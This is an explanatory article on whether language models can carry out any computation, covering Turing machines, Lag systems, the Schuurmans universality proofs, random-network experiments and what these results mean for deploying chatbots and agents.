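# Latent computing ability in large language models and what it means for safe deployment

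## What language models are trained to do, and what it means to run a program

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. Although the original training task is only prediction, the resulting models can also add numbers, write software and follow a list of rules step by step, much as a computer follows a program. Developers plan for some of these abilities, but others go unnoticed until someone happens to find an input that triggers them. People disagree about whether such hidden computing ability makes a model less safe to deploy, partly because "run a program" can mean several quite different things.

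### Predicting text

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a scheme that keeps "beautiful" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence of tokens gives the probability of the whole sequence:

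$$P(\text{the cat sat}) = P(\text{the}) \times P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times P(\text{sat} \mid \text{the cat})$$

The upright bar stands for "given". A good model of English rates "the cat sat" far above "sat cat the".

Training for next-token prediction needs no human labels, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. The training program gives the network the beginning of a passage and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The penalty depends only on the prediction, so it does not constrain how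 the network computes it.

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to its prediction of the next token. The journalist Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even today's frontier models can't solve a complex problem in a single pass.

In autoregressive decoding, a surrounding program generates text by repeatedly running the network and appending the predicted token to the input. The program can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The parameters don't change during this process, so in a standard model the text so far determines the probabilities for the next token, and the growing text serves as the memory of the process.

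That memory is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) studies a generalised form of decoding that appends new tokens to a sequence of any length as the window advances along it. The paper proves that this process can carry out any computation in principle.

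In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each later forward pass takes the reasoning so far as part of its input. Hashim compares this to writing down your working in a hard maths problem, and credits the technique with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the past two years.

After this first stage, called pretraining, a network can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers get that behaviour from further training stages, together called post-training. In supervised finetuning, they supply inputs paired with the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and a reward signal scores them, which helps because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. Van Duijn and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the basis of modern reasoning models.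 An LLM still produces text by predicting the next token after post-training, but "just predicts the next token" no longer fully describes what developers trained it to do.

### Turing machines

The standard definition of a program predates electronic computers. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, set out to capture what a person can calculate by rote, and did so with an imaginary machine. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank. A head sits over one square at a time. The current state and the symbol under the head together fix the next step: what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, with Turing's option of staying put added, the program is a function

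$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \rightarrow \Sigma \times \{L, R, N\} \times Q$$

where $Q$ is the finite set of states, $\Sigma$ the finite set of symbols, and $L$, $R$ and $N$ stand for left, right and no move. The tape never runs out, and there is no limit on the number of steps.

A machine that inverts bits, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, needs only three rules. The version in the University of Cambridge's *What is a Turing machine?* slides the tape to the right under a fixed head, which comes to the same thing as moving the head to the left:

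| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invert | 0 | 1 | Left | Invert |
| Invert | 1 | 0 | Left | Invert |
| Invert | Blank | Blank | None | Stop |

Suppose the machine starts on the tape 110 with its head over the final 0. The first rule applies, so the machine writes a 1 and moves left, leaving 111 with the head over the middle symbol. There it reads a 1, so it writes a 0 and moves left again, leaving 101. It changes the leftmost 1 to a 0 in the same way, leaving 001. The head is now over a blank square, so the machine stops.

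More useful machines work the same way with more states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that adds. The machine represents a number $n$ as a block of $n+1$ ones, so 3 + 4 starts as four ones, a 0 and five ones. It erases the first 1, replaces the separating 0 with a 1, and erases one more 1 at the left. The remaining eight ones represent 7. The rules refer only to marks, and the machine counts as adding because people have agreed to read those marks as numbers.

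Each of these machines has one job built in. Turing next designed a machine that reads its job from the tape. He devised a code that writes any machine's rules as a string of letters. A state is a D followed by some number of As, and a symbol is a D followed by some number of Cs. If blank, 0 and 1 are symbols zero, one and two, the first rule of the bit inverter becomes DADCDCCLDA. A universal Turing machine starts with a machine's description on its tape, along with a record of that machine's current situation. It searches the description for the rule that matches the situation, writes out the situation that results, and repeats. One fixed machine can therefore do the work of every other, given the right text to start from. Turing used it to show that some questions about programs have no general mechanical answer. What is now called the halting problem is one such question.

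A system is computationally universal if it can carry out any algorithm on any input, given unlimited memory and time. This is treated as the upper limit of computation because of the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, which states that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper and no ingenuity.

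Nobody has proved the thesis mathematically, because one side of it is an informal idea. Turing conceded that the arguments for it are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The evidence is still strong. Logicians have proposed many formal definitions of an effective method, some of which look nothing like a tape and a head, and all have turned out to define the same class of functions. But the thesis concerns only which functions a machine can compute, not how much time or memory it needs. A computable function can require more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

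A Turing machine without its tape is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them as inputs arrive. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. A finite automaton can invert bits if it receives them one at a time and outputs each answer as it goes, because the bit inverter never rereads anything it wrote.

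A finite automaton can't do a task that requires an open-ended count. MIT's *Unbounded Space Computations* gives the example of checking that a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose an automaton with ten states is given each of the strings made of one to eleven a's. There are more strings than states, so at least two of them, say those with three a's and seven, must leave it in the same state. It then responds to whatever follows in the same way, so if it accepts three a's followed by three b's, it also wrongly accepts seven a's followed by three b's. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer strings. Adding an unbounded tape removes this limit, and lecturers at Simon Fraser University introduce the strongest model of computation as a finite-state machine with a tape attached.

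By this standard every physical computer is a finite automaton, since its memory is finite. We call a laptop a general-purpose computer because its memory is very large and its owner can add more. LLMs are similarly limited, since their parameters and context windows are finite, so anyone who describes a model as universal should explain where the unlimited memory would come from.

### Three ways a model can run a program

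A chatbot asked for 47 + 38 and told to reply with only the answer will probably print 85. It may have added the numbers or recalled the answer from its training text, and a single correct sum doesn't show which. If it added them, it used internal computation, meaning that it did the work in the network's activations (the intermediate values of a forward pass) and wrote none of it down. A person reading the conversation sees only the question and the result.

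When asked to add 4,783 and 9,658 with the working shown, the model writes that 3 and 8 make 11, so put down 1 and carry 1; that 8, 5 and the carried 1 make 14, so put down 4 and carry 1; and so on to 14,441. This is written computation, in which the steps happen in text that the model generates and then rereads. It resembles Turing's account of a human calculator, who can observe only a limited number of symbols at once and has only finitely many states of mind. Turing argued that extra symbols on the tape can stand in for a more elaborate state of mind. A chain of thought similarly helps a network make up for the limit on how much it can compute in one pass.

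In the third case, the model has access to a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code. The model writes `print(4783 + 9658)`, and the software around the model, called the harness, passes that line to the interpreter and puts the output, 14441, into the context window. This is external execution, because the interpreter does the addition rather than the network.

The three overlap in practice, and a single reply can involve all of them. Each token of written working comes from a forward pass, so written computation consists of many small internal computations, and a request to an interpreter is itself text. But they have different limits, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. A model that multiplies twenty-digit numbers flawlessly with Python may be very bad at it without. Someone who wants to know what a model is doing can read its written working, although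 Hashim cautions that this is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model. External execution leaves code that an overseer can inspect and relies on a tool that the deployer can switch off, while internal computation offers neither. Universality is also easy to achieve with external execution, because the interpreter is already a general-purpose computer.

### Latent, unintended and autonomous

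Worries about hidden computation tend to run three further ideas together.

An ability is *latent* if a model shows it on some inputs, or after light further training, but not by default. A computation is *unintended* if neither the model's developer nor its deployer specified or authorised it. A computation is *autonomous* if it proceeds without a person directing each step.

Autonomy is a weaker property than it sounds. Turing distinguished automatic machines, whose every move follows from their rules, from choice machines, which at certain points must wait for an outside operator to decide. In that sense a pocket calculator doing long division is autonomous, though nobody thinks it has goals. An LLM's autonomy depends heavily on its harness, which can call the same network once to answer a question, or repeatedly through rounds of reasoning, acting and observing with no human in between.

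A furniture shop might set up a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries. If a customer pastes in the three rules of the bit inverter and the tape 110, and the chatbot replies 001, it has shown a latent ability that ordinary questions about deliveries would not have revealed. The computation is unintended, and it is slightly autonomous because the customer doesn't direct the individual steps. It is also harmless and costs the shop a fraction of a cent.

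Computation can be dangerous without being unintended, latent or autonomous. For example, a thief might install a model on a private computer and order it to write and test software for breaking into other people's bank accounts. The thief is the deployer and gets exactly the computation they specified, so by definition none of it is unintended. It isn't latent if the model writes such code for anyone who asks, and it isn't autonomous if the thief approves every line.

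None of the three properties implies another, and none is dangerous in itself. For example, a model that produces Welsh only when someone writes to it in Welsh has a latent ability that its developer intended. A coding agent that works through a company's test suite overnight is autonomous and is doing exactly the job it was given.

An argument that latent computing ability makes a model unsafe may start from a proof that generating text can carry out any algorithm, or from an experiment in which a model shows a skill nobody trained it for. It takes several more steps to show whether, and how, either result should change a deployer's decisions, such as which tools to connect, how much of the model's reasoning to monitor, or whose text to allow into the context window.

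## How generating text can carry out any computation

To carry out any computation, a language model needs unlimited memory outside its context window. In a series of papers, the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans first attached an outside memory to a model and later used the generated text as the memory.

Researchers had already proved universality for several kinds of neural network, but they could choose the parameters. They showed that some network of a given design could simulate a Turing machine, often by packing data into parameters of unlimited precision, and left open whether training would ever produce such a network. Schuurmans used existing models without changing their parameters.

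### A model with an outside memory

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) used a short Python program to connect Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a memory that stores values under names. One entry in the memory holds the next prompt. The program fetches that prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to, and sends it to the model. It then searches the reply for assignments, such as an instruction to add 1 to a stored number, and applies them to the memory. A reply can also replace the stored prompt, which is how the computation moves to its next instruction.

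Schuurmans used this computer to simulate U15,2, a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols that Neary and Woods published in 2009. Because U15,2 is universal, anything that simulates it correctly can run any program. In state A, for example, the machine writes back whatever it reads and moves right. It stays in state A if the symbol was a 1 and goes to state B if it was a 0.

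Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. The prompt for state A begins with worked examples of assignments and conditions. It then gives the instructions for reading a 0, a condition that replaces them with different instructions if the current symbol is a 1, and a request for the result. The Python program fills in the current symbol before the model receives the prompt, so the model only has to evaluate one condition and copy the right string. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state has the same instructions for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans ran all 29 with greedy decoding, and the model answered every one correctly.

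Other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM succeeded only after Schuurmans rewrote every instruction to use only "if, then", because it could not reliably handle "if, then, else" conditions.

The weak point of the result is the Python code. It updates the head's position by adding or subtracting 1, looks up the symbol there and writes the new one. Schuurmans restricted the code to operations that a finite automaton can perform, mainly searching text for fixed patterns, so that it would not be universal by itself. But a Turing machine is a finite automaton joined to an unlimited memory, so this restriction doesn't settle how much of the result is due to the model. In their 2024 paper, Schuurmans and colleagues conceded that the parsing code "offload[s] computational responsibility from the language model", and set out to eliminate it.

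### Using the text as the memory

Ordinary decoding can't supply the memory. A model can keep generating text forever, but once the text outgrows the context window, the model reads only the most recent tokens and can't retrieve older ones.

*Generalized autoregressive decoding* changes which tokens the model reads. The window starts at the beginning of the text instead of the end. The model reads the first windowful, the surrounding program attaches the new token to the far end of the whole text, and the window moves forward by one token. If the text starts with $n$ tokens $s_1 \ldots s_n$ and the window holds $N$ of them, then after $k$ tokens have joined the end, the next one is

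$$s_{n+k+1} = M(s_{k+1} \ldots s_{k+N})$$

where $M$ stands for the model's choice under greedy decoding. Suppose the text has ten tokens and the window holds three. The model reads tokens 1 to 3, and its output becomes token 11. It reads tokens 2 to 4, and its output becomes token 12. At the ninth step it reads tokens 9, 10 and 11, the last of which is its own first output. Everything the model writes eventually comes back into the window, however long the text has grown.

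If the input fits inside the context window, this procedure is the same as ordinary decoding. For longer inputs, Schuurmans and colleagues admit that it "might seem peculiar", because the model was trained to predict the token just after the window, not one that belongs thousands of tokens further on.

*Extended autoregressive decoding* also lets the model append several tokens before the window moves. The model generates tokens until it produces a special stop token. The program discards the stop token, adds the other new tokens to the end of the text and moves the window forward. Chatbots already end their replies with a stop token, so this change departs less from normal practice than the first one.

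### Lag systems

This way of decoding matches a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system works on a string of symbols and has a finite list of rules, each of the form

$$x_1 \ldots x_N \rightarrow y$$

At each step it does three things:

1. It finds the rule whose left side matches the first $N$ symbols of the string.
2. It appends the rule's right side, $y$, to the end of the string.
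3. It deletes the first symbol.

A Lag system stops when no rule matches or when a rule produces a halt symbol. Deleting the first symbol has the same effect as moving a context window past it. A language model under extended greedy decoding is therefore a Lag system with one rule for every text that could fill its window.

A Lag system that inverts bits needs to read only one symbol at a time. Its rules are 0 → 1 and 1 → 0, and it halts when # reaches the front. On the string 011# it runs as follows:

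| Steps completed | String | Front symbol | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 011# | 0 | Append 1, delete the 0 |
| 1 | 11#1 | 1 | Append 0, delete the 1 |
| 2 | 1#10 | 1 | Append 0, delete the 1 |
| 3 | #100 | # | Halt |

The answer, 100, stands after the #. Without that marker the system would go on to invert its own output, and would never stop.

The same arrangement can also provide memory, which inverting bits doesn't need. With the rules 0 → 0 and 1 → 1, each symbol moves unchanged from the front of the string to the back. The string then works as a queue, a store in which items leave in the order they arrived. Computer scientists have long known that a finite automaton with an unlimited queue can do anything a Turing machine can, because it can reach any symbol by moving the ones ahead of it to the back.

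A Lag system has no internal state to carry over from one step to the next, and neither does a language model reading a new context window. The string must therefore hold all the information needed for later steps, including the state of the Turing machine being simulated.

### Moving the head around the string

Schuurmans and colleagues solved this by making each symbol of their Lag system combine three items: a tape symbol, the Turing machine's state if its head is at that square, and a marker that helps move the head. Each rule reads two neighbouring symbols.

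Moving the head to the left is easy. Suppose the string is `a b [c] d`, where the brackets mark the position of the head. At each step, the rules move the front symbol to the back, where it is marked only if the symbol that followed it was marked. The string becomes `b [c] d a`, then `[c] d a [b]`, then `d a [b] c`, then `a [b] c d`. The letters are back in their original order, and the mark has moved one place to the left. The full system has separate markers for the beginning and end of a move, so that the head stops after one place.

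Moving the head to the right is much harder. A rule reads a symbol and its right-hand neighbour, but never the left-hand one. By the time `d` reaches the front, `c` has gone to the back, so no rule can pass the mark from `c` to `d`. Instead, a marker has to travel left round the circle until it reaches `d` from the other side. This takes several extra markers. One stays in place to record where the head started, while a fast one and a slow one travel round the string like the second and minute hands of a clock.

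This simulation is extremely slow. Each application of a rule is a separate query to the language model. On a string of $n$ symbols, simulating one leftward step of the Turing machine takes $2n$ queries, and an ordinary rightward step takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$. With 100 symbols, that is 200 queries for a leftward step and 980,400 for a rightward step. The proof still holds because universality allows unlimited time, but the method is impractical for running software.

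### Why some rules append two symbols

If every rule deletes one symbol and appends one, the string's length never changes. A string of fixed length over a finite alphabet has finitely many arrangements, so the system must eventually halt or repeat an earlier arrangement. Running it until one of these happens therefore shows whether it ever halts. The halting problem is undecidable for universal systems, so this system can't be universal. It is equivalent to a *linear bounded automaton*, a Turing machine that can't leave the squares its input occupies.

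The Lag system can lengthen its simulated tape by using a marker, #, at the end. When the head moves right onto the marker, a rule appends two symbols in its place: a blank square with the head on it, and a new #. This makes the string one symbol longer, as if the Turing machine had moved onto a fresh square of tape. Only the rules for this situation append two symbols, and they require decoding to be extended as well as generalized. Generalized decoding alone adds exactly one token for every token the window passes, so memory could never grow.

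The result extends to n-gram models, a much older and simpler kind of language model that predicts each word from a table of how often it follows the previous few. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that extended greedy decoding of a 4-gram model, which predicts from three preceding symbols, can simulate any Turing machine if the table has the right entries. Universality under this kind of decoding therefore requires very little of the model. It only needs to apply a finite set of rules without mistakes, because the growing string serves as memory.

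### Checking 2027 rules

Applying the construction to U15,2 gives a universal Lag system with 2027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. Of these rules, 2011 append one symbol and 16 append two. The researchers then had to show that a real language model could apply all of them.

The researchers chose gemini-1.5-pro-001, a publicly released Google model, and gave each of the 262 symbols a two-token code. The query at each step consists of a long system prompt followed by the next two symbols in the string. The system prompt never changes and contains copies of the entire rule set, so the model has to find the matching rule and write out its right side. After some experimentation, the researchers found a prompt that worked for every rule. To test it, they set the model to greedy decoding, fixed its random seeds and queried it with the left side of each rule. All 2027 replies matched the right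 side of the rule.

A finite number of checks can prove something about infinitely many programs, just as a finite set of facts about digits covers every possible addition. There are 200 such facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. Applying them column by column gives the right total for numbers of any length.

The argument for the model is by induction. The starting string is correct by construction. If the string is correct at some step, then either the computation is over or the first two symbols match the left side of one of the 2027 rules. The rest of the 68,644 possible pairs never reach the front of a properly prepared string. The model's reply depends only on the fixed system prompt and those first two symbols, and the researchers have already checked the reply for each matching pair. So the next string is correct too, and so is every string after it. A user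 can run a different program by encoding it and its data in the starting string, without changing the rules or the system prompt.

The software around the model still copies out the next two symbols, puts the system prompt in front of them and attaches the reply to the end of the string. It follows this routine at every step, whatever the symbols are, except that it stops at a halt symbol. The 2023 code had to calculate a memory address and look up its contents, a job the rules handle in the 2024 system. This is a real improvement, but the loop that feeds the string through the model is still as essential to the computation as the model.

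The proof also relies on two idealisations. The string must be able to grow without limit, which no physical computer allows, and the model must always give the same reply to the same query, because one wrong symbol among millions could ruin everything that follows.

### Repeating the proof on an open model

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (January 2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans turned this argument into a general method called proof by simulation. Their Lag system also simulates U15,2 but is slightly smaller. It has 1857 rules over 249 symbols, and 14 of the rules append two symbols.

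The recipe needs a codebook, which translates the symbols of the Lag system into inputs for the model. No two symbols may share a code, so that a decoder $D$ can always recover the symbol from the encoder's output $E(s)$. Let $S$ be the system prompt and $h$ the stop symbol. For every rule $s_1 s_2 \rightarrow t$, the model $M$ has to satisfy

$$M(S\,E(s_1)\,E(s_2)) = E(t)\,E(h)$$

and for rules that append two symbols it has to produce both codes before the stop. If a model passes all 1857 tests, the induction argument shows that it can simulate the Lag system on any input. The output must use the same code as the input because the model will later read its own output back.

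Lewandowski and colleagues met this condition in two ways. The first used a trained model, for which they chose the codes by hand and searched for a system prompt. They had already found a prompt for a later version of Gemini, but Google retired that version, so nobody outside the company could rerun the check. They repeated the work on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose parameters Meta has released for anyone to download. An automated search wrote the prompt by trial and error, combining a description of the task with feedback about the rules the model had just got wrong. With the final prompt, the model applied all 1857 rules correctly.

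### Networks that nobody has trained

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with a conjecture, which they called extreme, that a language model with random parameters is almost certainly a universal computer already and that training on text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. Schuurmans (2025) announced in the talk *Language Models and Computation* that decoding supports universal computation "even without pre-training", and the 2026 paper contains the experiment.

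An untrained network can't follow a system prompt because it hasn't learned language, so the researchers left the prompt out and searched for a codebook instead. They froze a network with random parameters and trained two small networks around it, an encoder that turns each symbol into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into the symbol.

Each round of training uses all 1857 rules. For each rule, the frozen network receives the codes for the two symbols on the left side, and the training program rounds the network's output to the nearest code in the codebook. If that is the wrong code, the program adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the output will land closer to the right one. Because the network can't change, the codes have to change until its responses agree with the rules. A run could last up to 20,000 rounds, though some succeeded after about 1,000.

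The researchers tried this with three network designs. The first uses attention, the mechanism in today's language models that lets each position in a text draw on the others. The second is a recurrent network, which updates a stored state as it reads. The third, which is less common, adjusts a small linear network as it reads and resets it before each new sequence. They tested each design with 30 sets of random parameters. Small networks sometimes failed, but once the codes were 64 numbers long, every run of every design produced a codebook that passed all the tests.

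Each success proves that one particular random network is universal under extended decoding, but the conjecture about random networks in general remains unproven. Thirty successes out of thirty are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten, and these networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model. Still, the experiment is good evidence that universality doesn't require huge amounts of text or one special design. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves programmability, their term for how easily this computing power can be used, rather than creating the power itself.

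It is probably fairest to say that the codebook holds the program and the random network executes it. The researchers trained the codebook on the same 1857 rules it had to pass, and its 16,000 numbers, 64 for each of the 249 symbols and the stop symbol, leave a lot of room for information about those rules. A sceptic could therefore argue that the computation is in the codebook and not in the network. But the encoder handles one symbol at a time, and each rule depends on a pair, so only the frozen network can combine the two codes into the right third one.

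An earlier experiment helps to separate computing from memorising. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, and trained only the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. With 1,024 numbers per token, these models reached 100 per cent accuracy on all four of their algorithmic tasks:

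| Task | Accuracy with 1,024 numbers per token | Accuracy with 16 numbers per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker earlier in the input | 100% | 7.5% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% |
| Judging whether a string of parentheses balances | 100% | 87.3% |

These scores come from test examples, whereas the codebook experiment needs no separate test cases because its 1857 rules are the entire task. In the parentheses task, the codes could not store an answer for every string, because the vocabulary has only four symbols and the strings run to as many as 60 parentheses. When Zhong and Andreas trained smaller models to memorise arbitrary associations between numbers, the frozen network learned under 5 per cent of them, against 81 per cent for a fully trained one, and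 stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter against 2.9. Random networks seem much better at supplying a regular procedure than at storing unrelated facts. The rules of the universal Lag system are mostly regular, since large families of them follow a single pattern.

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) proved in *Fixed Universal Transformers* that, with probability 1, a random transformer can exactly reproduce the behaviour of any transformer in a given class if someone chooses the right embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. The embedding, in their words, "plays the role of a program", because it encodes the parameters of the network being imitated.

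Liu and colleagues' result covers only networks made entirely of attention layers. By "universal" they mean that a random network can imitate other networks with the same number of layers, not that it can run any algorithm. If each layer has more than one attention head (a unit that computes its own attention pattern), the width the random network needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. To imitate a network with twelve layers and eight heads in each, the proof requires an embedding more than 68 billion times as wide as that network's input. They also show that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that copies the other network's attention patterns. A suitable program for a random network may therefore exist but be far too large for anyone to write down.

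## What the universality proofs say about a particular model

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and a critic warns that it has a latent ability to run any program at all. If the critic is relying on the universality proofs, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some language models can carry out any algorithm under extended decoding.
2. The chatbot generates text in much the same way, so it can too.
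3. The power to do this lies in the model and not in the software around it.
4. Some prompt would therefore make the chatbot run any program, so it has the ability latently.

Researchers have proved the first statement for the models they checked, each with its own system prompt or codebook. A newer and more capable model would probably pass the same check, since it only has to find a pair of symbols in a list of rules and copy out the answer. The other three statements are much less certain.

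### The chatbot as a finite automaton

The chatbot has a fixed context window, and ordinary decoding never brings back text that has left it. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton by treating every possible content of the window as one state. A toy model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a three-token window has eight states. If it continues 011 with a 0, the window becomes 110. Greedy decoding always makes the same move from the same state, so without new input the model must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself forever. User input can move it to a different state, but only to one of the same eight.

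Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) reach the same result with a different argument in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*. A trained model has a bounded size and parameters of finite precision, so a Turing machine could simulate it with a fixed amount of tape. Such a machine is no more powerful than a finite automaton. They conclude that no single LLM can simulate every Turing machine.

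The usual reply is that every physical computer is finite too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a finite automaton must be weak. A model with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million has $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ states. Its window holds about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes, and people have done plenty of useful computing with less. But the reply only puts the model in the same class as a laptop, which can run any program that fits in its memory. Even that comparison is generous, because a laptop reliably reads back every byte it stores, and only experiments can show whether a model can make full use of its window.

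Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also prove that an LLM can imitate any Turing machine that stays within a fixed number of tape squares. However, someone has to train the LLM for that particular machine, and its vocabulary must include every possible configuration of the tape. With two symbols and fifty squares, that is more than $10^{15}$ "words". The theorem is about what someone could build in principle, and we can infer very little from it about an existing chatbot.

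### What the outer loop contributes

The universality proofs get round the finite window by changing the loop that feeds text to the model. Viriyasuthee shows how much depends on that loop by keeping the window finite and varying the memory that the surrounding program provides:

| What the surrounding program allows | Equivalent machine |
| --- | --- |
| The model reads only its window | Finite automaton |
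| The model splits a task into a limited number of subtasks, finishes each one and returns to the task above | Finite automaton with a stack |
| The same, but the model can also look up its earlier results under an unlimited supply of labels | Turing machine |
| The model moves freely among its earlier notes and rewrites them | Turing machine |

A stack is a store in which the last item added is the first removed. A machine with one stack can check that a string has as many b's as a's, which a finite automaton can't do, but it can't check that a string has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. Viriyasuthee places ReAct, a common design for agents that alternate between reasoning and using tools, in the class of machines with one stack. Adding ordinary document retrieval doesn't help if the model can make only finitely many different queries.

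*Memory makes computation universal, remember?* (Garrison, 2024) gives an even simpler example. A unit that checks whether a number is greater than zero can only output yes or no. If it can store its previous results, it can count, and counters are building blocks for more complex programs.

So universality is a property of the model and the loop together. The proofs use the model only to look up rules accurately, so the system would still be universal if someone replaced Llama with a printed table of the 1857 rules. The model still contributes something, just as a processor does even though it isn't universal without memory. A deployer can learn more from the harness. A chatbot whose conversations end when the window is full can't do open-ended computation, but the same model may be able to in an agent that saves notes and rereads them.

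### If untrained networks are universal too

Small random networks passed the same kind of universality test as Llama, so passing it is no evidence that Llama is capable or dangerous.

In Lewandowski and colleagues' view, programmability distinguishes a trained model from a random network. Anyone who knows English can ask a trained model to invert the bits of 110, but they would first have to train a codebook to get the same result from a random network.

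This answer is reasonable, but it concedes most of what the critic needed. If almost any network has this computing power without training, a deployer should care about programmability and can ignore universality. The claim that training adds no computing power is also true only in a special sense. The random networks became universal after the researchers chose new codes for the input and output symbols. A chatbot's users can't do that, because they type tokens whose codes the developer has already fixed. The codebook experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could program a random network by typing.

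Hsu and Lai (2026) come closer in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They keep the whole random network fixed, including its codes, and change only a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors placed before the input. They prove that, with probability 1, a suitable soft prompt exists for every function in a broad class of reasonably smooth ones. Each vector in the prompt represents one example input and its answer. The attention layer averages the example answers, giving most weight to the examples nearest the new input.

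The prompt therefore contains the function, written out as a table of samples, and the table can get very long. With $n$ examples, the error bound shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the input really varies and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures the function's smoothness. For the smoothest case and two dimensions, halving the bound takes four times as many examples. For ten dimensions it takes 64 times as many. And nobody can type a soft prompt. Finding ordinary text that does the same job is a search over discrete tokens, which is much harder.

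Lewandowski and colleagues define programmability only as a degree of ease, so comparing two models requires choosing a measure. A sensible one would start with a fixed set of programs and a fixed searcher, such as a person with a chat box or an algorithm with access to the parameters. The tester would record how many attempts the searcher needed, how long the successful prompt was, and how often it gave the right output on inputs the searcher had never tried. The choice of searcher matters a great deal, because a random network is useless to an English speaker but not to a training algorithm with access to its parameters.

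Zhong and Andreas made measurements of this kind on random transformers. In one test they trained only the input and output codes, using a collection of children's stories. With 512 numbers per token, the random network's average penalty was 2.64, against 1.35 for a fully trained network. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 7 and 26 per cent for the correct next token. A fully trained network with 32 numbers per token did about as well as the random one, and it had 0.7 million trainable parameters where the random one had 10 million. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense.

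Zhong and Andreas explain this with their finding that the trained codes steer the network's activations into a few dimensions, where the network already performs something like the computation the task requires. This works for tasks that need few dimensions, such as the arithmetic in their earlier tests. When they trained codes to make random transformers imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. A random network can therefore be programmed fairly well for addition, but much less well for language.

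### Whether the codebook does the work

Philosophers have raised a more extreme form of the suspicion that the codebook is the real computer. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, including a rock, implements every finite automaton. John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, using the example of a wall running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, saying that a system runs a program would mean nothing.

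*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument in detail. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep disturbing it. We can therefore label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and those in the other minutes B. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton would. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, because whoever chooses the labels already knows the sequence they have to match.

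Chalmers replies that matching one run isn't enough, because an automaton's rules also cover states it never entered and inputs it never received. A real implementation would have followed those rules too, and nothing about the rock guarantees that it would. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only a narrower claim, that over a finite period any open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This claim may matter for theories of the mind, the subject of the dispute, but it doesn't help a deployer, who needs to know how a system will respond to inputs that nobody has sent yet.

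Chalmers also found that a requirement about unvisited states is too weak by itself. Suppose an automaton tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer. A device that always outputs zero would count as implementing it, provided the device also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays where someone sets it. Chalmers therefore requires a complex program's state to have separate parts, each in its own physical region, that affect one another as the program specifies. A sham implementation with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, making it about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps.

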